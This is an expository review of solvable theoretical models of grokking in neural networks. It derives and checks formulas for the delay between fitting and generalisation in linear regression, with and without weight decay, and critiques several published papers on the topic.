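# Solvable models of grokking and what they predict about when generalisation happens

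## Grokking and the quantities a theory of it must predict

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when a machine learning model fits its training data early but performs well on unseen data only much later. The delay can be a thousand times as long as the time the model took to fit the training data. Researchers at OpenAI described and named the phenomenon in January 2022, and most explanations since then have been qualitative. A smaller body of work studies models simple enough for the delay to be calculated by hand, from linear regression to two-layer networks that learn arithmetic.

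### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to fill in tables of binary operations. Such a table lists the result of a ∘ b for every pair of symbols a and b. The operation might be addition or division modulo 97, or the composition of two permutations of five objects. The network received each number as a bare symbol, so the input did not show that 5 follows 4. They trained each network on a random fraction of the equations and tested it on the rest.

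Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss, a finer measure of error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell.

Researchers usually draw these curves with a logarithmic time axis, on which each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, because the fitting phase would fill only the first thousandth of a linear axis. But a logarithmic axis can make a climb that lasts for most of the run look like a sudden jump after a long wait. If the plot runs from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the stretch after step 100,000 fills a sixth of a logarithmic axis and nine tenths of a linear one.

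The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the training set held 25–30% of the equations in the permutation table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves moved nearly together, so there was little grokking. Weight decay, a steady pull of all parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions, but the famous division run grokked without it. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

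Later work has settled on modular addition as the standard task, in which a model predicts (a + b) mod p from a and b. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, showed that grokking on this task does not require a transformer. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs, giving it each number as a "one-hot" vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1 marking the number. The network reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance, and took about ten times as long to reach 100% test accuracy. Modular addition is also useful because one can write down weights that solve it.

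### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

Let f(θ; x) be the output of a model with parameters θ on input x. The training loss L(θ) averages a penalty for wrong outputs over the n training examples. For regression the usual penalty is the squared error, which gives

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(θ; xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. Classifiers more often use the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns low probability to the right class. The test loss is the same average taken over fresh examples from the same source. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model is right.

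Gradient descent lowers the training loss by small steps against its slope. With learning rate η (the size of each step) and weight decay λ, one step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλθ.

The last term shrinks every parameter by the fraction ηλ, and the whole step is gradient descent on L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. As the steps become very small, the procedure approaches the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ, called gradient flow. Most of the theory uses gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than recursions. A flow time t corresponds to t/η steps.

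Weight decay adds its own timescale. If a combination of parameters has no effect on the training loss, only weight decay changes it, so it decays as e^(−λt) and shrinks appreciably in about 1/(ηλ) steps. That is five million steps for the network of Lyu and colleagues (η = 0.002, λ = 0.0001) and a thousand at the usual settings of Power and colleagues (η = 0.001, λ = 1). Raw step counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing results from different papers.

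Two more terms describe the situation in which grokking becomes possible. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. It is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to do this, so that many different settings of θ interpolate. The transformers of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 parameters outside their symbol embeddings, against fewer than 5,000 training equations in the division run. All interpolating settings fit the training set equally well, but they may differ completely on other examples. The one with the smallest ‖θ‖² is the minimum-norm solution, and weight decay favours it. Which interpolating setting training reaches first depends largely on the starting weights. The simplest way to vary these is to change the initialisation scale α, the factor that multiplies them.

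### Lazy and rich training

A neural network is hard to analyse because its output depends on its parameters in a complicated way. Close to the starting parameters θ₀, however, a first-order expansion describes it well:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(θ₀; x) lists how sensitive the output on x is to a small change in each parameter. The expression is linear in θ, though it can still be a complicated function of x. The network is therefore a linear regression whose input features are the entries of ∇f(θ₀; x), fixed at the start.

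How such a model generalises depends on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀; x) · ∇f(θ₀; x′).

The kernel is large when the same parameters matter for both inputs. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, without weight decay, the chain rule gives the change of the output on any input x, seen or unseen:

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training example changes the prediction on x in proportion to its remaining error and its kernel similarity to x. If inputs that share an answer have high kernel similarity, fitting the training set also corrects the test predictions. Otherwise, the training errors can go to zero while the test predictions move to wrong values.

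Any smooth model follows its linear approximation for the first few steps of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training lazy when the model keeps doing so until training stops. They found that if the model's output is zero at the start, multiplying that output by a large constant makes training lazy, because the parameters then need to move only a tiny distance to reach the targets, which hardly changes the features. Large initial weights have the same effect in a network of q layers that has no bias terms and whose activations scale in proportion to their inputs, because multiplying the starting weights by α multiplies the output by α^q. Making the network very wide or shrinking the labels can also make training lazy.

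In rich training the features change to suit the task, and K changes with them. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking is this transition, in which the network first fits the data with its initial features and then learns better ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because linear models also grok and their features never change. Weight decay complicates the picture further, because in the networks that Lyu and colleagues analysed it shrinks the weights a great deal early in training, yet their direction barely changes and the classifier still behaves like one built on the initial kernel.

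### Measuring the delay

The fitting time t_fit is the first step at which training error falls below a set threshold. The generalisation time t_gen is the first step at which test error does, and the delay is t_gen − t_fit. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) used a threshold of 99% accuracy for both. One of their two-layer networks, trained on 20% of the modular addition table, reached 99% training accuracy at step 1,000 and 99% test accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. They describe test accuracy between those steps as near chance, at about 19.9%. Chance among 97 possible answers is about 1%, so the network had already partly generalised, which a 99% threshold does not show.

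The delay between fitting and generalisation depends on the loss thresholds used to define them, as well as on the training run. For example, if the training loss falls as e^(−0.1t) and the test loss as e^(−0.001t), with t in steps, then at a threshold of 0.1 the fitting time is 23 steps and the generalisation time is 2,303. At a threshold of 0.01 they are 46 and 4,605, so the delay doubles although the curves are the same. The ratio between the two times stays at 100. If the two losses fell at the same rate from different heights, the delay would not depend on the threshold. A formula for the delay therefore has to state its thresholds or show that they don't affect the result.

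If the test threshold is stricter than the training threshold, there is a measured delay even when the training and test curves coincide. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, avoid this by requiring a test threshold at least as lenient as the training one. They also define the time of fitting as the last step at which the training loss is above its threshold, so that a temporary dip below it does not count as fitting.

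Loss and accuracy can give quite different pictures of the same training run. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a regression model and counted a prediction as correct when its squared error was below a tolerance τ. In their setting the errors follow a bell curve, and the accuracy is erf(√(τ/2ℓ)), where ℓ is the mean squared error and erf is the error function of statistics. If ℓ falls tenfold in each unit of time, from 1,000τ to τ/10, the accuracy at successive moments is 2.5%, 8%, 25%, 68% and 99.8%. The loss does not change abruptly, and Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in their model is an artefact of the accuracy measure. Kumar and colleagues track the loss because it drives training and because, in regression, one can move the accuracy curve at will by changing the tolerance.

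### What counts as a solution

A model of grokking is solvable if one can derive its delay without running it. In the best case, as in the linear regression of Levi and colleagues, there is a closed formula for the parameters at every moment, and one can solve for the times at which fitting and generalisation reach the threshold. Without such a formula, one may still be able to prove bounds. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps to fit and a larger lower bound on the number to generalise. This guarantees a delay, though the actual delay may be much longer than the guaranteed one. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the delay only up to a constant factor, which is enough to show how it scales with λ but not to predict a step count.

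Another approach replaces thousands of parameters with an equation for a few summary variables. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a classifier with one useful input feature and many useless ones. When the useful feature is weak, the weights on the useless ones settle quickly, leaving approximately a single equation for the weight on the useful one. Such a reduction is accurate only while the fast and slow variables change at very different rates, so it needs to be checked against simulation.

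Whatever the method, one can ask of each model whether generalisation comes at all, when it comes, and how abruptly.

Experiments are least reliable for determining whether generalisation will ever happen, because every run has to stop. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network from five random starts. Four networks generalised, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when its run ended at step 400,000. Their mean delay of 72,000 steps excludes the fifth network and so understates the typical delay. In a solved model, one can let time go to infinity and see where training ends up. Gning and Dohmatob set the generalisation time to infinity when the target is never reached. Generalisation may also not last. Lyu and colleagues constructed tasks on which a network reaches perfect test accuracy and much later loses it, which they call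 "misgrokking".

A theory of grokking should predict how the time of generalisation depends on λ, α and the amount of data, since these are the quantities an experimenter can vary. This time also varies across random initialisations, which limits how closely any single predicted value can match the observed times.

Abruptness needs its own explanation, because a long delay could also end in slow improvement. Lyu and colleagues report that without weight decay their modular addition network still eventually generalises perfectly, but the transition is no longer sharp. With weight decay and very large α, they prove that a broad class of networks keeps to the initial kernel until time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ and has left it by (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.1, the window between these times is a fifth as long as (ln α)/λ, the time at its centre. The transition is therefore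 sharp relative to the time already elapsed, and looks sharp on a logarithmic axis, but the window may still be very long in steps.

### Notation

The source papers use the same letters for different things. The table gives each letter's meaning from here on and lists the conflicting uses beside it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Conflicting use |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Weight decay | Dimension ratio in Levi and colleagues |
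| γ | Dimension ratio d/n: input dimensions per training example | Weight decay in Levi and colleagues; margin of a classifier in Lyu and colleagues; rate at which the weights shrink in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* |
| α | Initialisation scale | Output scale in Kumar and colleagues and Chizat and colleagues |
| ε | Threshold on the loss | Tolerance (here τ) in Levi and colleagues; signal strength (here s) in Gning and Dohmatob; match between kernel and task in Kumar and colleagues |
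| p | Modulus in modular addition | Target accuracy in Gning and Dohmatob; an exponent in Lyu and colleagues |
| θ | All parameters of the model | Contribution of the useful feature in Gning and Dohmatob |

Constant factors differ as well. Xu and colleagues describe the starting weights by their variance ν², which grows as α², so a delay proportional to ln ν² grows as 2 ln α. Levi and colleagues omit the ½ in front of the squared loss, so matching their one-output formulas to the definitions above requires doubling their learning rate and halving their weight decay.

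## Linear regression without weight decay

Linear regression is the simplest model with a formula for the delay. Levi and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on noiseless data. With more examples than input dimensions, only the correct weights fit such data exactly, so the model cannot memorise the training set. Even so, its test error can reach a given level long after its training error does.

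### The error vector and its two measures

Each input x has the label T·x, where T is a fixed vector of d weights called the "teacher". Gradient descent fits another linear function, the "student" S·x, to n labelled examples. Each coordinate of each input is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Levi and colleagues also draw the entries of T and of the initial S at random, with variance 1/(2d), so the squared distance between the two vectors starts at about 1. Both d and n are large, and the results depend on them only through the dimension ratio γ = d/n.

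Let D = S − T be the error vector. On an input x the student is wrong by D·x, so the training loss is

L_train = (1/n) Σᵢ (D·xᵢ)² = DᵀΣD, where Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, which measures how much they vary in each direction. Fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, so their covariance is the identity matrix and the test loss is L_test = ‖D‖². Both losses depend on the same vector D, but the test loss counts errors in all directions equally, while the training loss weights them in proportion to the variance of the training inputs in each direction.

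Gradient flow on the training loss gives dD/dt = −2ηΣD, with the solution D(t) = e^(−2ηΣt)D(0). (The factor of 2 appears because the loss has no ½ in front.) Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue ν, the error shrinks as e^(−2ηνt). The smaller ν is, the longer an error lasts and the less it adds to the training loss. At ν = 0.01, a squared error in that direction adds a hundredth as much to the training loss as to the test loss, and gradient descent corrects it a hundred times more slowly than at ν = 1.

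In high dimensions the initial error is spread almost evenly over the eigenvectors, so the losses become averages over the eigenvalues:

L_train(t) = E[ν e^(−4ηνt)], L_test(t) = E[e^(−4ηνt)].

Xu and colleagues object that this derivation is not rigorous. However, Levi and colleagues found excellent agreement between its predictions and simulations with 1,000 input dimensions, without fitting any parameters.

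It also follows that dL_test/dt = −4ηL_train. The test loss never rises, and it falls at a rate proportional to the training loss. Once the training loss is small, any remaining test loss can only fall slowly.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If there are many more examples than dimensions, Σ is close to the identity, all its eigenvalues are close to 1 and the two losses coincide. With fewer examples, chance makes the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the resulting spread of eigenvalues when d and n are large. For γ < 1 their density is

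p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πγν), for ν between ν₋ = (1 − √γ)² and ν₊ = (1 + √γ)².

The eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73 at γ = 0.1, and between 0.0026 and 3.80 at γ = 0.9. Their average is 1 in both cases, but at γ = 0.9 the slowest direction learns nearly 400 times more slowly than the average.

Advani and Saxe (2017) combined this law with the exponential solution in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, five years before grokking was named. They were studying overtraining, in which the test error reaches a minimum and then rises, and found it worst when the number of examples equals the number of parameters.

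### The length of the delay

Late in training, only the directions with eigenvalues near ν₋ still contribute to either loss. Both losses then fall at the same exponential rate, 4ην₋, and the test loss is larger by the factor 1/ν₋. The test loss therefore reaches any given level later by the time it takes to fall by that factor, which is ln(1/ν₋)/(4ην₋). Substituting ν₋ = (1 − √γ)² gives the formula of Levi and colleagues:

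delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η(1 − √γ)²).

With η = 0.01, the delay is about 41 steps at γ = 0.1 and about 56,000 at γ = 0.9. The slower decay contributes a factor of 178 to this 1,400-fold increase, and the wider gap between the losses contributes the remaining factor of 8.

Levi and colleagues measure both times at 95% accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance τ. This accuracy corresponds to a loss of τ/4. The formula is exact only as τ goes to zero, and it has a large error at 0.001, the tolerance they mostly use. Solving the two loss equations directly, again with η = 0.01, gives the following times in steps.

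| γ | τ | Fitting time | Generalisation time | Delay | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 273 | 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 31,400 | 74,000 | 42,600 | 56,000 |

A stricter tolerance lengthens the delay, but it lengthens the fitting time by a larger factor. At γ = 0.9, the ratio of generalisation time to fitting time drops from 9.5 to 2.4 between the last two rows. On the usual logarithmic time axis, the curves move closer together as the formula becomes more accurate.

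### One dimension per example, and beyond

As γ approaches 1, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and the delay grows as ln(4/(1 − γ)²) / (η(1 − γ)²). Halving 1 − γ multiplies the delay by a little more than four. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the formula gives about 10.5 million steps.

At γ = 1 the formula gives infinity because there is no longer a slowest rate. In the limit of many dimensions, the training loss still falls as t^(−3/2) and the test loss as t^(−1/2), so the delay at a fixed tolerance is finite. With τ = 0.001, the student fits the data after about 2,700 steps and generalises after about 127 million.

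When γ is above 1, there are fewer examples than unknown weights, so a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The error in the corresponding directions, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace, never changes. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/γ of its initial value, which is one third at γ = 1.5. Without weight decay, this model therefore generalises late only when γ is below 1, and the delay is long only when γ is close to 1.

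Other linear models also slow down near a critical ratio. Gning and Dohmatob find that the weights on useless features in their classifier settle very slowly near γ = 1. In ordinary linear classification, the critical ratio is the one at which a plane can barely separate the training classes.

### Initial weights, label noise and several outputs

Multiplying the student's initial weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect as dividing the tolerance by that factor. Levi and colleagues say both that larger initial weights lengthen the delay and that they leave the results unchanged. The formula contains no tolerance, so α does not affect it. At a fixed tolerance, however, the delay grows with α. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, raising α from 1 to 10 lengthens the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 36,000. Above γ = 1, large initial weights permanently impair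 generalisation because their components in the frozen directions never change.

Label noise raises the final test loss, contrary to what Levi and colleagues argue in the published version of their paper. They argue that noise of variance σ² adds a constant to the training loss and leaves the student's path unchanged, so the test loss still goes to zero. That would be right if the noise were redrawn at every step, because it would average out, but with a fixed training set the student fits the noise along with the signal. Advani and Saxe's solution contains a term for this, which is largest in the directions with small eigenvalues and takes longest to build up there. For γ < 1, the test loss measured against noiseless labels ends at σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is nine times the noise variance at γ = 0.9. Finishing at 95% accuracy with τ = 0.001 would require a noise variance below about 0.00003, compared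 with a variance of 0.5 for the labels themselves. In this model, a long delay can therefore end in good generalisation only if the labels have almost no noise.

When the teacher and student have several outputs, the number of outputs, d_out, has two opposing effects on the delay. The loss is averaged over the outputs, which divides the effective learning rate by d_out and lengthens every timescale. But Levi and colleagues also scale the weights so that the loss starts at 1/d_out, and they score a prediction by its squared error averaged over the outputs. With a thousand outputs and τ = 0.001, the student's error therefore starts at the tolerance, and there is almost no delay. According to the first version of the paper, the delay is longest at about 50 outputs when γ = 0.9.

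### Weight decay and a hidden layer

Levi and colleagues do include weight decay, although Xu and colleagues write that they do not. In their model, weight decay adds λ (half of their constant, because of the missing ½) to every eigenvalue ν, which speeds up the slow directions. It also pulls the student towards zero and so away from the teacher. For γ < 1 and small λ, the test loss levels off at a value proportional to λ²/(1 − γ)³, and the training loss at one proportional to λ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the final test loss is a hundred times the final training loss, and with τ = 0.001 the student never reaches 95% test accuracy if λ exceeds about 0.0008.

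Levi and colleagues also give a shorter delay for cases in which weight decay matters, ln(1 + √γ)/(2η(1 − √γ)²), or about 12,700 steps at γ = 0.9. They don't derive it, and their own loss equation implies that weight decay lengthens the delay as λ approaches the limit of 0.0008 from below, because the test loss flattens out just under the required level and takes longer to reach it.

Above γ = 1, weight decay removes the student's initial weights in the frozen directions in a time of order 1/(ηλ), but the teacher's weights in those directions remain unknown. The student's initial weights and the teacher's weights contribute equally to the error there, so weight decay removes only half of the permanent test loss. At γ = 1.5, the final loss drops from a third of the initial loss to about a sixth.

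The model also extends to a network with one hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, the network still computes a linear function, and its error vector follows the same equation, except that the learning rate is multiplied by h/d_out², where h is half the sum of the squared weights. Levi and colleagues treat h as constant at its initial value of ½, so a network with five outputs learns 50 times more slowly than the single-output student. The predicted curves matched networks with 1,000 inputs and 50 or 200 hidden units, and also fitted a network with 200 nonlinear (tanh) units well.

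Holding h constant amounts to assuming lazy training. The paper justifies this by the small learning rate, but the learning rate multiplies the speed of both D and h, so it can't hold h still while D changes. The width of the network keeps h nearly constant by making the targets small compared with the weights. The agreement therefore extends the theory to wide networks that keep their initial features, but provides little evidence about networks that learn new ones.

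For comparison, Levi and colleagues trained one network that does learn features, a two-layer network with squared activations, on addition modulo 48, using between 50% and 90% of the addition table. If the input dimension is counted as 2p for modulus p, γ ranges from 0.046 to 0.083. The delay grew roughly as 1/(γ − γ\*)², with the critical value γ\* fitted to the data. The shape resembles the linear formula, but the linear theory puts the divergence at γ = 1, more than ten times higher than any ratio they used. γ also varied by less than a factor of two, which is a narrow range for estimating an exponent. Levi and colleagues call these results preliminary.

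### Is the late jump an artefact?

Levi and colleagues call the late jump in accuracy an artefact because the tolerance is not used in training, so the student's learning doesn't change when its loss crosses the level at which accuracy climbs. They therefore don't see the jump as a sign of a change from memorisation to understanding.

An example with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001 supports this explanation of the jump. When training accuracy reaches 95%, at step 2,400, the test loss has already fallen to about 2% of its initial value, so the student has learned most of the rule. Test accuracy is still only about 17%, which makes it look as if the student has memorised its data. The remaining 20,500 steps reduce an error that is already small. A more lenient tolerance would have shown good generalisation much earlier in the same run.

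Kumar and colleagues found a similar case in a student-teacher task taken from earlier work on grokking. The training and test losses fell together throughout, but the accuracy curves showed a dramatic delay only at some tolerances. Classifiers have no adjustable tolerance, but their accuracy can hide progress too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input. Its accuracy can remain zero because a wrong answer may still be slightly more probable. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise attributes much of the striking appearance of grokking to the choice of metric.

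The argument works less well for the delay itself. In their discussion, Levi and colleagues call late generalisation itself an artefact that reflects no dynamical property, but their own formula contradicts this. In the formula, the time between the training and test losses reaching the same level depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance, which is a property of the dynamics. At γ = 0.9, the test loss ends up 380 times as large as the training loss at the same moment, however the predictions are scored.

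Kumar and colleagues distinguish grokking in accuracy from grokking in the loss, where the training loss falls while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls only later. They show that a run can grok in accuracy without grokking in the loss. Their two-layer network for modular addition, trained without weight decay, grokked in both. It reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs, when its training loss was about 0.06. Its test loss fell below 0.06 only after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, which is also when test accuracy rose. Accuracy followed the loss here, much as Levi and colleagues would expect, but this doesn't explain why the test loss fell late.

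The linear model can't settle this question. With clean labels its test loss falls from the first step, so by the definition of Kumar and colleagues it never groks. Its test loss also can't stay high until the data have been fitted and then fall to zero. Even at γ = 1, only about 5% of the initial test loss remains when the student reaches 95% training accuracy at τ = 0.001. Above γ = 1 more remains, but without weight decay the additional loss is permanent. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks such rises, as well as the special weight structures that networks form on modular addition. They do not offer it as a general theory of grokking.

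A long delay in the loss therefore needs a process that keeps changing the model after it has fitted its training data. Feature learning and weight decay are two candidates. Weight decay can do this even in linear regression, where Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting delay.

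## Linear regression with weight decay

When a linear student has more weights than training examples, the data leave some combinations of its weights undetermined. In the model of Levi and colleagues, gradient descent without weight decay never changed these combinations, so they kept their random starting values. Weight decay removes those values at a slow, known rate, which delays generalisation by an amount that one can calculate. Xu and colleagues proved that this delay occurs, but in their main experimental setting the student generalises only in the sense that it loses its random starting values.

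### Two parts of the weight vector

Xu and colleagues use a fixed function φ to turn each input x into m features, and the student predicts θ·φ(x). A teacher with weights θ\* labels n examples without noise, where n is smaller than m. The student's starting weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance α².

Let Φ be the n × m matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples. One step of gradient descent is then

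θ ← θ − (η/n)ΦᵀΦ(θ − θ\*) − ηλθ.

The middle term is always a combination of the rows of Φ. It therefore helps to write θ as θ∥ + θ⊥, where θ∥ is a combination of the rows and θ⊥ is perpendicular to all of them. Changing θ⊥ alters no training prediction, so the training loss does not act on it. Only weight decay does, and after t steps

θ⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ⊥(0).

The training data constrain θ∥. Along an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ/n with eigenvalue ν > 0, the student's weight approaches ν/(ν + λ) times the teacher's, and each step multiplies the distance to that limit by 1 − η(ν + λ). If λ is much smaller than all of these eigenvalues, the student fits its data before weight decay has noticeably changed θ⊥.

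Training ends at the ridge solution, which minimises the training loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² and has θ⊥ = 0. When λ is small, this solution is close to the minimum-norm solution. A student that started with zero weights would reach the minimum-norm solution without weight decay. Xu and colleagues therefore describe grokking in this model as a change of prior, from an unsuitable one, set by the random starting weights, to a suitable one.

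### The 1/(ηλ) timescale

Suppose that the features vary equally in all directions, with variance 1/m in each, so that a typical feature vector has length 1. The test loss is then ‖θ − θ\*‖²/m. The m − n unconstrained directions contain starting weights with a total squared size of about (m − n)α². If the teacher's weights are small by comparison, the test loss after fitting is

L_test(t) ≈ (1 − n/m) α² (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ.

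For small ηλ the last factor is close to e^(−2ηλt), so the test loss reaches a threshold ε at

t_gen ≈ ln((1 − n/m)α²/ε) / (2ηλ).

Halving the weight decay doubles this time, and without weight decay it is infinite. The initialisation scale α appears only inside the logarithm, so multiplying α by ten always adds ln(10)/(ηλ) steps.

Larger starting weights also increase the fitting time. The slowest constrained direction shrinks at rate η(ν_min + λ), where ν_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ/n, so multiplying α by ten adds at most about ln(10)/(η(ν_min + λ)) steps to the fitting time. This is less than the increase in the generalisation time, so the delay grows with ln α.

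### The theorem and its conditions

Xu and colleagues prove that the delay exists for any fixed feature map whose feature vectors have length at most b. Let ε be the threshold on the training loss, c ≥ ε the threshold on the test loss, and ω the smallest variance of the features in any direction. For a large enough constant C, the theorem requires

n ≥ C b⁴‖θ\*‖⁴ ln(1/δ) / ε²,

m − n ≥ C max{ln(1/δ), ‖θ\*‖²/α², c/(ωα²)},

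λ ≤ (1/C) min{ε/‖θ\*‖², b√ε/‖θ\*‖},

and a learning rate below 1/(λ + b²). With probability at least 1 − δ, the two times then satisfy

t_fit ≤ ln(6b²‖θ(0)‖²/ε) / (2ην_min),

t_gen ≥ ln((m − n)α² / (2(√(c/ω) + ‖θ\*‖)²)) / (4ηλ),

and the test loss eventually falls below ε and stays there.

The condition on n ensures that the ridge solution generalises. The teacher's weights also fit the data exactly, so the ridge solution can't have a larger norm than θ\*. By a standard argument, if a student's norm is no larger than the teacher's, its error on fresh examples exceeds its error on the n training examples by at most an amount proportional to b²‖θ\*‖²/√n. The condition makes n large enough to keep this gap below ε.

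The condition on m ensures that the student generalises badly after fitting. The starting weights in the unconstrained directions must be larger than the teacher's and must produce a test loss above c even if the features vary little in those directions. The ln(1/δ) term makes it unlikely that the random weights happen to be small.

Weight decay must be weak because it also pulls the student's predictions away from the labels. The training loss of the ridge solution can be as high as (λ/2)‖θ\*‖², and the condition on λ keeps this below ε. The limit on the learning rate prevents the steps from overshooting.

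These conditions alone do not imply that generalisation happens later than fitting. But the bound on t_fit does not depend on λ, while the bound on t_gen grows as 1/λ, so a small enough λ guarantees a delay of any desired length.

### A worked case

In their default case, Xu and colleagues use n = 100 examples, m = 1,000 features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and α = 1. The features are independent normal draws with variance 1/m, the teacher's weights have norm 1, and both thresholds are 0.01.

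The Marchenko–Pastur law puts the non-zero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/n between about 0.0047 and 0.0173. The training loss starts near 0.5 because its definition includes a factor of ½. If every constrained direction were learned at the slowest rate, the loss would reach 0.01 after about 410 steps. Averaging over the eigenvalues gives a fitting time of about 210 steps.

By then the test loss has fallen only from 1 to about 0.87. The formula for t_gen gives ln(90)/0.0002, or about 22,500 steps. Including the teacher's weights in the unconstrained directions, which the student never learns, raises this to about 23,000. Part of the delay comes from the definitions, because Xu and colleagues include a factor of ½ in the training loss but not in the test loss. With the same factor in both, the student would count as generalising about 3,500 steps earlier.

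For features of this kind, Xu and colleagues simplify their bounds to

t_fit ≤ ln(14mα²/ε) / (2ην_min) and t_gen ≥ ln((m − n)α²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ),

which give at most about 1,500 steps for fitting and at least about 12,000 for generalisation. The second bound is low partly because of simplifications in the algebra. The separate theorem they prove for the persistence of poor generalisation gives about 16,300 steps when applied directly. Most of the remaining gap comes from two cautious steps in the proof: it counts only half the expected squared size of the starting weights, and it allows for the teacher's weights pointing in the most favourable direction.

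The default case does not satisfy all the conditions of the main theorem. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing eventual generalisation with 95% confidence would require at least 200 million examples. The learning rate of 1 is also above the stated limit, though training is stable. The two bounds on the times still apply because they require weaker conditions.

The table shows how changing one setting at a time affects the direct estimates, in steps. The generalisation times ignore the teacher's weights.

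| Change from the default case | Fitting time | Generalisation time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 22,500 |
| λ = 0.00001 | 210 | 225,000 |
| α = 10 | 560 | 45,500 |
| n = 500 | 1,300 | 19,600 |
| m = 10,000 | 200 | 23,000 |

Experiments by Xu and colleagues show the same trends. Weaker decay delays generalisation, larger starting weights delay both fitting and generalisation logarithmically, and the number of features has little effect. With fewer examples, the model fits the training data sooner.

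In the experiments of Power and colleagues, the generalisation time rose steeply as the training set shrank, while the fitting time stayed within the same range. In the table, cutting the data from 500 examples to 100 delays generalisation by only about 15%, so ridge regression cannot explain their result.

Unlike the model without weight decay, ridge regression has a long delay in the loss itself. At γ = 0.9, the test loss of Levi and colleagues' student had fallen by 98% by the time the student fitted its training data, compared with about 13% here. The delay looks more abrupt when measured by accuracy. When Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was at most 0.01, test accuracy showed the familiar plateau followed by a rise. In the default case, this accuracy would be about 9% at the fitting time.

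### Forgetting the random start

A student that predicted zero for every input would already pass the test in the default case. Its error on an input is θ\*·φ(x), and the features have variance 1/m in every direction, so its test loss is

‖θ\*‖²/m = 1/1,000 = 0.001.

The randomly initialised student starts with a test loss a thousand times that of always predicting zero. It counts as having generalised once its loss falls to the threshold, which is still ten times the loss from predicting zero.

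The student also never does much better than predicting zero. The 100 examples reveal the teacher's weights in 100 of the 1,000 directions, which hold about a tenth of the teacher's squared norm. The test loss therefore levels off at about 0.0009, only 10% below the loss from predicting zero. Almost all the late improvement happens because the student's starting weights decay away.

This does not depend on the chosen numbers. The simplified bounds assume that ε exceeds ‖θ\*‖²/m, which is equivalent to assuming that predicting zero passes the test. The conditions of the main theorem imply the same whenever the features vary equally in all directions. In that case, n examples can determine only a fraction n/m of the teacher, and the theorem can guarantee a low test loss only because the teacher's outputs are already small.

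Xu and colleagues use a teacher with norm 1 and a student whose starting weights have a norm of about 32. In Levi and colleagues' model, the teacher's weights are as large as the student's starting weights, so a large test loss remains even after weight decay has removed the part that comes from those starting weights.

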